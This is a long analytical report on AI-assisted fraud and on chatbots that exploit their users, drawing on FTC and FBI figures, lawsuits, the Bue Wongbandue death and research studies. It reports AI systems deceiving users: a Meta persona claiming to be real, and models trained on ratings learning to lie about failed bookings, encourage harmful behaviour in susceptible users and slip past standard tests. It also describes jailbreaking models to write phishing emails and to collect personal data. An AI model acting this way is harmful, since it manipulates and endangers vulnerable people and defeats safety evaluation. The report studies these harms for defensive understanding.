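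Complaints also leave out most victims. The FTC cites an estimate that 4.8% of people defrauded by mass-market scams complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and fewer than half of fraud reports include an age. When the FTC made its complaints website easier to use, reporting rose most among older adults. The old site had evidently put off some older victims, so the real difference in how often young and old people lose money may be smaller than the reported difference.

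### Why other research disagrees

Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) conclude in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that researchers do not agree on whether older adults are easier to defraud. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), who developed anti-fraud training for older adults, report in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* that several experiments have found older people more likely than younger people to click on fraudulent emails.

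These experiments and the FTC's figures can both be right, because they measure different things. An email experiment measures the chance that one message succeeds, while complaints reflect how many scams succeed over a year, which also depends on how many people encounter. A 25-year-old who shops, looks for work and invests online may fall for more scams than an older person simply by encountering more of them, even if each one is less likely to succeed.

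In a long-running survey of older Americans, the share who said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022 (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*). Most of that period came before chatbots were in wide use. The question was also vague enough that some people may have counted failed attempts.

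In a study that followed 304 people from 2018 to 2022, age did not predict who would report fraud. But only 19 people reported any, and the average age at the start was 62, so this result is weak evidence about people over 80. There is less research on younger victims, as *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan* points out.

The number of approaches, n, is the hardest part to measure. In one experiment, automated accounts chatted with scammers while posing as people of different ages, and the scammers preferred the one posing as an older widow. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues cite this in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (2024) as a sign that criminals deliberately target older people. The experiment is good evidence of whom scammers prefer once a conversation has started, but a gang that texts random numbers doesn't know anyone's age when it sends the first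 message.

### Decline, loneliness and money worries

Older people have more experience to draw on, but many become slower at weighing new information and solving unfamiliar problems. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* describes research linking weaker memory and slower thinking to greater self-reported susceptibility to scams. In another study it cites, older adults with weaker executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control impulses, were worse at detecting deception. The link was strongest in people aged 80 and over.

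A phone call makes these difficulties worse because the caller sets the pace. Older victims of people posing as FTC officials often told the real FTC that threats of legal action made them act before they could think or consult anyone. Decline may also begin before anyone notices it. Leguizamon and colleagues describe susceptibility to financial exploitation as a possible early sign of later impairment, so a person's first large loss could come before any diagnosis.

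DeLiema and colleagues studied loneliness by surveying 934 households known to have sent money to scammers. US postal inspectors had intercepted the payments and passed on the return addresses. People reported more frauds in the past year if they felt lonelier, had little or no emergency savings, or had habits that expose them to scams, such as entering sweepstakes and answering calls from unknown numbers.

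More frequent contact with friends and family made no measurable difference, and neither did living with other people. People can feel lonely while living with others, and relatives who call regularly may never hear about the payments. But the survey can't show that loneliness causes fraud, because losing money and hiding it from relatives could also make a person lonely. The researchers chose only households with a known victim, so their results are about how often victims lose money, not who becomes a victim.

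More than a third of the respondents reported no fraud in the past year. Some of the intercepted payments may have been older than that, or another member of the household may have sent them. Some respondents probably never realised they had answered a scam, which is a problem for any survey that asks people whether they have been victims.

Leguizamon and colleagues tested whether a six-question survey could identify people at risk of fraud. The questions cover how aware people are of their finances and how financially vulnerable they feel. Of the 96 people with the highest scores in 2018, 12 later reported fraud, compared with two of the 103 with the lowest scores. A bank or doctor offering extra help to everyone in the high-scoring group would have reached 12 of the 19 eventual victims, along with 84 people who reported no fraud.

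### Bad days and unfamiliar languages

Susceptibility can be temporary. Jane Isay, a former book editor, was 81 and living independently when she got a message on her computer to phone about a problem with her bank account. The man who answered said that thieves were about to take $35,000 and that she must withdraw it first. He told her not to call the bank, claiming the thieves had taken it over. She kept her phone on so that he could direct her, and went to a second branch when the first did not have enough cash. There, a teller warned her in a note that it was a scam.

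"I was completely taken in," Isay said in Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026). Nothing in her account suggests cognitive decline. The caller told her there was an emergency and gave her a reason to distrust the people who could have contradicted him. The same tactics could work on a tired 35-year-old.

Grief and distress can have a similar effect for longer. Months after her husband died, Marie Ardito received a call from a supposed grandson who needed bail money. She later learned that the caller had used details from the obituary. A human impersonator seems more likely to have made the call, although Generations, a publication of the American Society on Aging, attributes the voice to AI cloning. The call came about seven years before the Generations article, in about 2019 at the latest, which was before the earliest cloning scam known to Ferraro.

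Ardito's case can't show how much bereavement raises the risk. Leguizamon and colleagues cite stronger evidence about distress from an earlier study. In that study, older adults with more symptoms of depression were more likely to become victims of fraud over the next four years, as were those with more education.

People with a limited command of the local language are plausibly at greater risk, though there is less direct evidence for this. Someone reading in a second language may miss odd phrasing that would warn a native speaker, and a recent immigrant may not know how the tax office normally contacts people. Complaints are a poor measure of this risk, because people who struggle with the language may also struggle to complain. The FTC's reporting websites, for example, are in English and Spanish. Speakers of less common languages may once have had some protection because few gangs could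 write to them in those languages, but machine translation has probably removed it.

### People who have already lost money

Having been defrauded before is one of the more consistent warning signs. *Who's at Risk and Why?* (Hu, Andrade and Chen, 2025) analysed data on 8,151 people aged 57 and over in China and found that earlier victimisation was associated with approaches by fraudsters, successful frauds and the amount lost, each measured separately. The American postal inspectors also saw the same victims repeatedly. Their first list had 16,903 usable return addresses but only 2,857 different ones, an average of nearly six payments from each.

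The circumstances that led to the first loss may still be there, and criminals may keep the details of victims who paid. Losing money also makes victims vulnerable in a new way, because they badly want it back. The operation behind the fake law firms, which OpenAI calls "False Witness", exploited that wish.

The scammers invented at least six law firms and posed as real lawyers. Victims selected themselves by answering the adverts, since anyone who did had probably lost money to a scammer before and still hoped to recover it.

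A website linked to the operation imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where a victim might go to report the original theft. The fake site's "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account. In messages drafted with ChatGPT, the scammers claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised them and promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money. They then asked for deposits and consultation fees in advance, as well as the "service fee".

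They also used ChatGPT to write confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. Criminologists call anyone who might step in to prevent a crime, such as a relative, a "capable guardian", and many scammers try to keep such people away. A Michigan woman in her 70s lost $175,000 to scammers posing as the actor Johnny Depp, and Novak reports that they told her to keep the payments secret from her family.

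According to OpenAI, FBI officials warned that the "False Witness" scam operation targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. The scammers' messages suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. The operation also messaged people who had not contacted it. OpenAI doesn't explain how the scammers got those people's details, so it is unclear whether they had a list of earlier victims.

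### Finding and sorting targets

Social media advertising lets a scammer choose an audience without knowing anyone's name. Date Bait looked for people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, presumably to find men with money. An earlier romance-baiting network that OpenAI banned often replied to golf posts by American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The hobby gave the scammers something to talk about, and the profession suggested a high income. Scammers who pose as celebrities look for victims in those celebrities' fan groups.

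Scammers use conversation to narrow their choice of targets further. Date Bait's chatbot began sorting men by offering a menu of women and relationships, and its link to Telegram tracked where each man had come from. The scammers' reports then listed each man's status, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value. Screening questions can sound like ordinary friendliness. If a widow mentions that she has just sold her house and that her children live abroad, a scammer learns that she has money and that nobody is likely to notice it leaving. A chatbot can ask far more people these questions than a human worker can.

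Criminals can also start with information about particular people. Gangs in Southeast Asia can buy contact databases, and some useful details are free. An obituary may name the widow, the grandchildren and the town where they live. A language model can collect such facts quickly. In the 2024 spear-phishing experiment, the AI system searched online for information about each volunteer and found accurate and useful material for 88% of them.

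A model might also infer things that nobody has published, for example that a man who posts about his late wife and his new one-bedroom flat probably lives alone. It is unclear how often criminals use models this way. Some will have little need to, since a victim may tell them the same things in the first few minutes of a chat.

### Emails sent to 108 older volunteers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written scam emails on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails, 268 in total. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. The researchers also tested models from six companies and found large differences in how often the models refused to write such emails.

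Because only 108 people took part, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Eight of the 12 clicks came from 91 emails written by Meta's model, while 73 emails written by OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models produced none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, and the emails also differed in what they offered.

The paper describes the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", but clicking does not show that someone would lose money to a scam. One successful email offered free coffee at a charity event, and someone who clicked on that might still refuse to enter a card number. The risk is real for some of them, though. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a genuine scam, but his bank declined the payment.

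The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails. Heiding and Lermen think this made them more cautious than usual, and that 11% is therefore too low. It could equally have made them more willing to open an unfamiliar email, because they were expecting emails from the researchers.

The experiment shows that some older people will click on emails that commercial models wrote. It can't show whether AI made the messages more persuasive, because it had no human-written emails for comparison, or whether older people are easier to deceive, because it had no younger volunteers.

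### Whether personal details make a scam work better

The 2024 experiment is more informative about personalisation. In it, 12% of people clicked on ordinary phishing emails, while about 54% clicked on emails that AI or a human expert had tailored to them. The tailored emails may also have been better written and offered something more attractive, so the personal details may not account for the whole difference. To isolate their effect, researchers would have to send the same offer with and without the details. The results may not apply to phone calls or long conversations, where a scammer has to persuade the victim to do much more than click.

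This 54% and the 11% in Heiding and Lermen's trial come from experiments with different emails and different volunteers, so the gap between them is not evidence that older people are harder to fool or that personal details make scams five times as effective.

Criminals have a reason to collect personal details even if the details don't make a message more convincing, because they can use them to find people with a lot of money to lose. A gang makes as much from one victim who loses $100,000 as from 200 who lose $500 each.

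## Chatbots that exploit the people who use them

Criminals who use chatbots to exploit strangers have to find their targets and get them to reply, but a chatbot's own users come to it willingly, often with a problem they have told nobody else about. Some deployers build chatbots to get information or money out of these users. Other chatbots may learn to exploit users during training without anyone intending it, because manipulative replies can earn better ratings than honest ones.

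### Chatbots built to collect personal details

The Date Bait receptionist and the Chinese studio's dating apps were both designed to make money from the people who chatted with them. There is better experimental evidence on chatbots designed to collect information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots and let them talk about whatever they liked. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience using a chatbot.

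The 12 chatbots combined three free language models with four styles of conversation, and about 125 people talked to chatbots of each style. The ordinary chatbots had no instructions to collect anything. The "direct" ones asked openly for personal details, while the "user-benefit" ones were meant to answer the person's question before asking. The "reciprocal" ones also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. All three models normally refused to collect personal details, so the researchers had to get around the models' safeguards.

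Chatbots in all three designed styles collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary chatbots, partly because the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for any. Comparing the designed styles with each other is more informative, because those chatbots asked at similar rates. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal chatbots collected significantly less.

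The paper nevertheless describes the reciprocal style as the most effective, because people trusted it more and were less likely to lie to it. The researchers compared some participants' answers with the records of Prolific, the website that had recruited them, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had used a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four a reciprocal one and three an ordinary one. One person said of a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, although a few people found their stories artificial. Users trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones.

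The researchers could check only some of the answers, so the trial can't show which style collected the most true information. But a criminal has good reason to prefer the sympathetic style even if it collects less information, because false details are useless and a suspicious user may leave before the chatbot asks for anything valuable.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a form that invited people to share personal details in exchange for a more personal chat. Only 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the chatbots designed to collect them. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, though some also revealed more sensitive details about their income or health. Participants were 37 years old on average and had used chatbots before, and no chatbot asked them for money. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot can collect the facts a scammer uses to choose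 victims, but not how often it could then defraud them.

### Training on users' approval

Companies can train a chatbot on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which are free and seem a reasonable guide to what people want. But people sometimes approve of a reply that harms them, or of a false one they can't check.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model simulated the users, because training a possibly harmful chatbot with real people would have been unethical and expensive.

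In each round, the chatbot talked to thousands of simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, without telling it to manipulate anyone. The new version talked to more users, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped improving.

The researchers deliberately set up situations in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating.

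| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking system fails | Not hearing about the failure | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something risky | A good experience after trying it | To play down the risks so that the user tries it |
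| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, but in this version every simulated user rewarded it. That is unrealistic, particularly for conversations that resemble therapy, because many real people would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to relapse.

The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users now gave good ratings to sensible advice, and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Each user had background information, which described the small group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even in a version where the background information did not describe anyone as gullible, so it could learn from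 other cues.

An example shows why training produces this split. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and two of them approve only of harmful encouragement while the other 98 approve only of sensible advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98 good ratings, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets two. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and give each what it approves of gets all 100. Training on ratings favours this last chatbot, even though it gets only two more good ratings than the one that gives everyone sensible advice.

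### Why average scores hide the harm

In that example, the chatbot's approval rate rises from 98% to 100% when the chatbot begins to harm two of its users. A manager who looked only at the average would see an improvement, and a reviewer who read a random sample of conversations would find nothing wrong in 98% of them.

Standard tests can miss the problem because their questions may contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before training.

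The obvious remedies did not work reliably either. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's test scores, making a harmful model look safer. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That helped in some situations, but in the booking experiment the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to spot.

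The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The results show what training can do if such users exist, but the experiments did not measure how many real people would give a thumbs up to harmful advice. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about companion chatbots that talk to the same person for months.

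### Evidence from real people and products

Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others that had lower stakes than the therapy conversations but used human raters, who judged a model's answers to factual and coding questions. Training on their judgements made the model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it made the model flatter users too much. OpenAI later said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This is good evidence that training on ratings can cause flattery outside a laboratory. But OpenAI described how the model treated users in general, and did not report that the model had learned to single out susceptible ones.

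The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio doesn't measure flattery, because the right answer to many ordinary questions is yes. The complaint also cites an MIT study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or they may have used it more because they were lonely.

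The complaint's most detailed example is Allan Brooks, who had not completed high school and came to believe that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Over several weeks, ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real and that he had broken modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversation and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures come from a single conversation that attracted attention because it had gone so badly. To find out whether ChatGPT treats susceptible people differently, researchers would need to compare many such conversations with those of other users.

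### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had never regained his full mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. On 25 March he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York, although his wife didn't know of anyone he could be visiting there.

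The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta created and offered through Facebook Messenger. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, drew on the full transcript, which the family provided. Bue's first message was just the letter "T". The chatbot began flirting with him, said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and suggested meeting in person. When Bue repeatedly asked whether it was real, it told him it was. It then gave him a New York address and a door code.

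His family tried to keep him at home and called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. He fell near a car park while hurrying to catch a train in the dark and died three days later from neck injuries.

The transcript is strong evidence that the chatbot's invitation caused the trip. It doesn't show that the chatbot caused the fall as directly, because the darkness, his hurry and possibly his health also contributed. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the chatbot's behaviour "directly led" to his injury and death. It is more accurate to say that he would probably not have been near that car park without the invitation.

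Meta had put a notice at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. It had also put the letters "AI" in small type under the persona's name, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Bue's daughter Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. His repeated questions suggest that he had doubts, which supports her view.

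Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be human. Its internal rules, which Reuters obtained, did not restrict these claims or chatbots' proposals to meet users. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic chats with children, calling the passages errors that conflicted with its policies. It kept the provisions that allowed romantic role-play with adults.

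Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. There is no evidence that this persona had learned from ratings to pick out confused men, but a chatbot can harm susceptible people without identifying them. Four months after Bue's death, the persona was still flirting and proposing meetings when a Reuters reporter tested it. It seems to have treated Bue and the reporter much alike, and the same behaviour was far more dangerous for someone who could not tell that the invitation was fictional.

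### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025, a coalition of 44 American attorneys general wrote to warn AI companies, including Meta and OpenAI, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Nine states later sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October.

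The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users into using the chatbot more and depending on it. Florida alleges more specifically that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations because longer conversations provide training data and lead people to buy subscriptions.

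Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If so, ChatGPT's behaviour resembles that of the chatbots that Zhan and colleagues instructed to collect information in their trial, though this would not show that OpenAI gave ChatGPT any such instruction.

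OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

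The states coordinated the eight October suits and used the same lawyers, and the complaints share long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. They could still be useful as evidence if they force OpenAI to release internal documents about how it trained ChatGPT and what it knew. Those documents could show whether the company chose a more flattering model because people used it more, which outsiders can't learn from reading chats.

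Private plaintiffs have brought dozens of other cases. In one, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Courts will have to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the illness, which can cause delusions by itself. The timing of the messages may help, particularly if the chatbot introduced a false belief rather than repeating one the user already held.

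### Exploitation, engagement and error

A chatbot exploits people when the company or deployer behind it benefits from deceiving them, or from a weakness that keeps them from protecting their own interests. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening because it is funny or helps them practise Spanish isn't being exploited merely because they keep coming back and the company earns a subscription.

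One way to judge a conversation is to ask whether the user would have continued it after learning the truth. Many adults flirt with characters they know are fictional. Bue asked whether the character was real, and a truthful answer would probably have kept him at home. But this test misses people who know that a chatbot flatters them and still can't stop using it, like a gambler who knows the odds. For them, it matters more whether the company keeps encouraging use that it can see is harming them.

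A chatbot's mistakes can do as much damage as exploitation. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If that happened, the advice was dangerous, but OpenAI had nothing to gain from a wrong dose. The suit calls this practising medicine without a licence, which is a different complaint from exploitation.

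Exploitation and error can be hard to tell apart in a single conversation. A chatbot that reports a failed booking as successful may have misread the booking system, but then it should sometimes also report successful bookings as failed. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, training pushed the false statements towards whatever earned approval. An investigator could look for the same pattern in a real product by checking whether its errors tend to please users or sell upgrades, and whether susceptible people get worse answers than others to the same question.

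The Brooks case shows why one example isn't enough to establish exploitation. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and he bought one immediately. The free version does have limits, so the advice may have been accurate. It would look much more like exploitation if records showed that ChatGPT recommended upgrades more often to delusional users than to others.

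## Why the harms grow after release and how slowly they are counted

In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. This account, in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. According to The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO's voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019), this was the first reported fraud of its kind, and the criminals used commercially available software.

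Seven years passed before the FBI published a separate count of AI-related fraud, in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the website where people report online crime to the FBI. The table lists some of the events from those seven years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The British energy firm loses €220,000 |
| February 2020 | A Pennsylvania attorney nearly pays bail after hearing what he believes is his son's voice |
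| January 2024 | Thousands of New Hampshire voters receive a fake call from President Biden |
| 2024 | A British engineering firm loses $25.6 million after a video call with fake colleagues, and researchers test automated scam calls on volunteers |
| December 2024 | The FBI warns that criminals are using generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, for financial fraud |
| August 2025 | Anthropic reports a romance-scam bot with more than 10,000 monthly users |
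| April 2026 | The FBI publishes its first count of AI-related complaints |
| September 2026 | Group-IB describes a phishing kit whose software makes the calls, and Anthropic describes dating apps run mostly by AI personas |

Recent years show more cases partly because more people were looking for them. Even so, criminals could buy voice software in 2019, and most of the large operations in this table took place at least five years later.

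### Why the harm arrives late

Falling prices explain part of the delay. A scam call like ViKing's cost about 39 cents in 2024 and would cost about 12 cents in late 2026. A scheme that loses money when a model comes out can therefore become profitable two years later, even if the model and the scammer are no more capable.

It also takes time for somebody to combine separate tools into one system. Scammers had used fake login pages and alarming emails for years before ATHR, the criminal product that Abnormal AI described in 2026, combined them with a voice agent. This made the agent more useful because it no longer had to transcribe passwords.

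A company that supplies one part of a system may not see the rest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write video scripts, split them into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into instructions for a video model. OpenAI could see the scripts and instructions but could not confirm which company's model had made the videos. A scam gang could divide its work among several companies in the same way.

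Many criminals also add AI gradually to operations they already run. OpenAI found this repeatedly among the groups it banned, including scammers, hackers and propagandists. All the scam operations it banned in 2025 used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. One scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to produce material for its frauds, organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts.

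A scam-centre gang already has workers, scripts and people to launder the money, so AI can increase its takings without changing the type of crime. The additional victims are counted as ordinary investment or romance fraud, so no new category appears in the statistics to warn people. It is hard to tell when this growth began, because researchers only started asking scam-centre insiders about AI in late 2024, and everyone they asked was already using ChatGPT.

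OpenAI's finding may understate how often criminals build something new, because a gang that designed a scam around a free model on its own computers would not be an OpenAI customer. The dating apps that Anthropic found in 2026 are an exception to the pattern, because AI personas were central to the business.

Once a method works, other criminals can copy it or buy it. The people who used the Telegram romance bot in August 2025 didn't have to work out how to write flirtatious messages with a language model, because the sellers had already done that. Copying takes time, since the first gang has to succeed and others have to hear about it. After that, the number of users can grow quickly even if the technology doesn't improve.

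Bans slow criminals down, but some continue with another company's model. In 2024 OpenAI stopped a covert political campaign that it called "A2Z". The next year Anthropic exposed another campaign and published details that allowed OpenAI to link the two to the same people. A Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT for phishing also researched how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead.

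Neither example involves a scam gang, and using several models doesn't prove that a ban forced anyone to switch. A group may prefer one model for translation and another for video. The Telegram bot is more direct evidence that scammers have alternatives, because it gave its customers access to models from several companies. If one of those companies had closed the seller's account, the seller could have kept the bot running on the others' models.

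People can keep using some models despite any ban. A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it could withdraw the update because the model ran on computers it controlled. A company that has published its weights can release a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

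People can therefore still exploit the weaknesses in those copies. Anyone who kept the three free models that Zhan and colleagues manipulated in 2025 could still use them in 2026, perhaps on cheaper computers. But so far, many scammers seem to have stayed with commercial services because they are convenient. The insiders in Southeast Asia used ChatGPT, although running a free model would have protected them from account bans.

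### What people had foreseen

Many of these harms were foreseen. In 2023, Schneier and Raghavan predicted that scammers would use chatbots to handle long conversations. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety document about the model, discussed voice imitation. Some of the delay therefore came from failing to act on warnings.

Voice cloning is the clearest example. After the 2019 fraud, companies that sold cloning software had good reason to ask for proof that the speaker had agreed to have their voice cloned. Six years later, most of the companies that Consumer Reports assessed still accepted the customer's word that they had consent, although Descript's spoken consent statement showed that a check could work.

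It is harder to say what companies should have done about some other predicted harms. A provider could have predicted years ago that scammers would use its model for translation, but refusing to translate affectionate messages would also have meant refusing many ordinary couples. Whether a company was slow to act depends on whether it had a practical remedy at the time, as well as a warning.

Warnings can also be premature. Even in 2025, none of the scam-centre insiders whom researchers interviewed knew of a fully automated romance-baiting scam. A company that had focused only on preventing them might have neglected the human scammers using its chatbot every day.

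### What the FBI counted

The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints it received in 2025 as AI-related. These made up 2.2% of all complaints, and their losses of $893 million were 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) covered the figures on 7 April 2026, so a theft from January 2025 took about 15 months to appear in a published total.

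The share was much higher for some crimes than for others. In the table, business email compromise means fraud by criminals posing as a colleague or supplier, usually to get a money transfer. The romance category also includes scams by people posing as relatives.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses labelled AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
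| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false relatives | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Calls from supposed relatives in distress cost victims a little over $5 million, according to the FBI, though politicians and journalists often quote the total alongside stories of cloned voices. A fake kidnapping might instead count as extortion, for which AI-related losses were $2.9 million. Even if cloned-voice calls caused all the losses in both categories, they would account for less than 1% of the total.

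People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%. They reported 37% of losses to all online crime, so these figures give little reason to think that AI-related fraud affects older people disproportionately. Both percentages are probably too low, because some complaints omit an age.

Older people's AI-related complaints averaged $112,000 in losses, compared with $28,000 for everyone else, including people who gave no age. But older people filed only 14% of AI-related complaints, compared with 20% of all complaints. They may encounter AI less often, or be less likely to suspect it and mention it.

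The AI-related complaints listed by crime type in the FBI's tables also don't add up to the total, although they should, because each complaint has only one crime type. They come to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million unexplained. The tables also give two different totals for AI-related losses involving cryptocurrency, $659 million and $742 million. The broad pattern probably holds despite these discrepancies, but the percentages for each type of crime are less certain than they look.

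### How a complaint gets the AI label

The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints as appropriate and can add details such as the type of crime. The label doesn't require proof that the criminals used AI, such as a recording or a voice company's records.

This definition could include frauds in which AI was only part of the sales pitch. Suppose a man loses $50,000 to a fake company that claims to trade cryptocurrency with AI. The trading system doesn't exist, and a person wrote every message he received. His complaint still refers to AI, so it meets the definition. Fake investments of this kind may help explain why investment fraud accounts for so much of the total, but the FBI does not report how many there were.

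The definition also leaves out frauds in which the victim never suspected AI. In 2025, OpenAI banned a network, probably based in Cambodia, that invited Americans to join WhatsApp groups about investing. A newcomer saw half a dozen people talking, including an "expert" and several investors with different levels of confidence. The scammers had produced the whole conversation and used ChatGPT to translate it from Chinese in a single block. A victim who reported the fake group would have had no reason to mention a language model.

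Some scammers try to hide their use of AI. One network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after months of online discussion about whether they were a sign of AI writing. Victims can also mistake a cloned voice for a real one, or a real voice for a cloned one.

The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the same gap would exist if most investment scammers had not used AI and every victim had identified it correctly.

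Other evidence better supports the FBI's conclusion. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If those groups use ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders described, AI played some part in billions of dollars of losses that are not labelled as AI-related.

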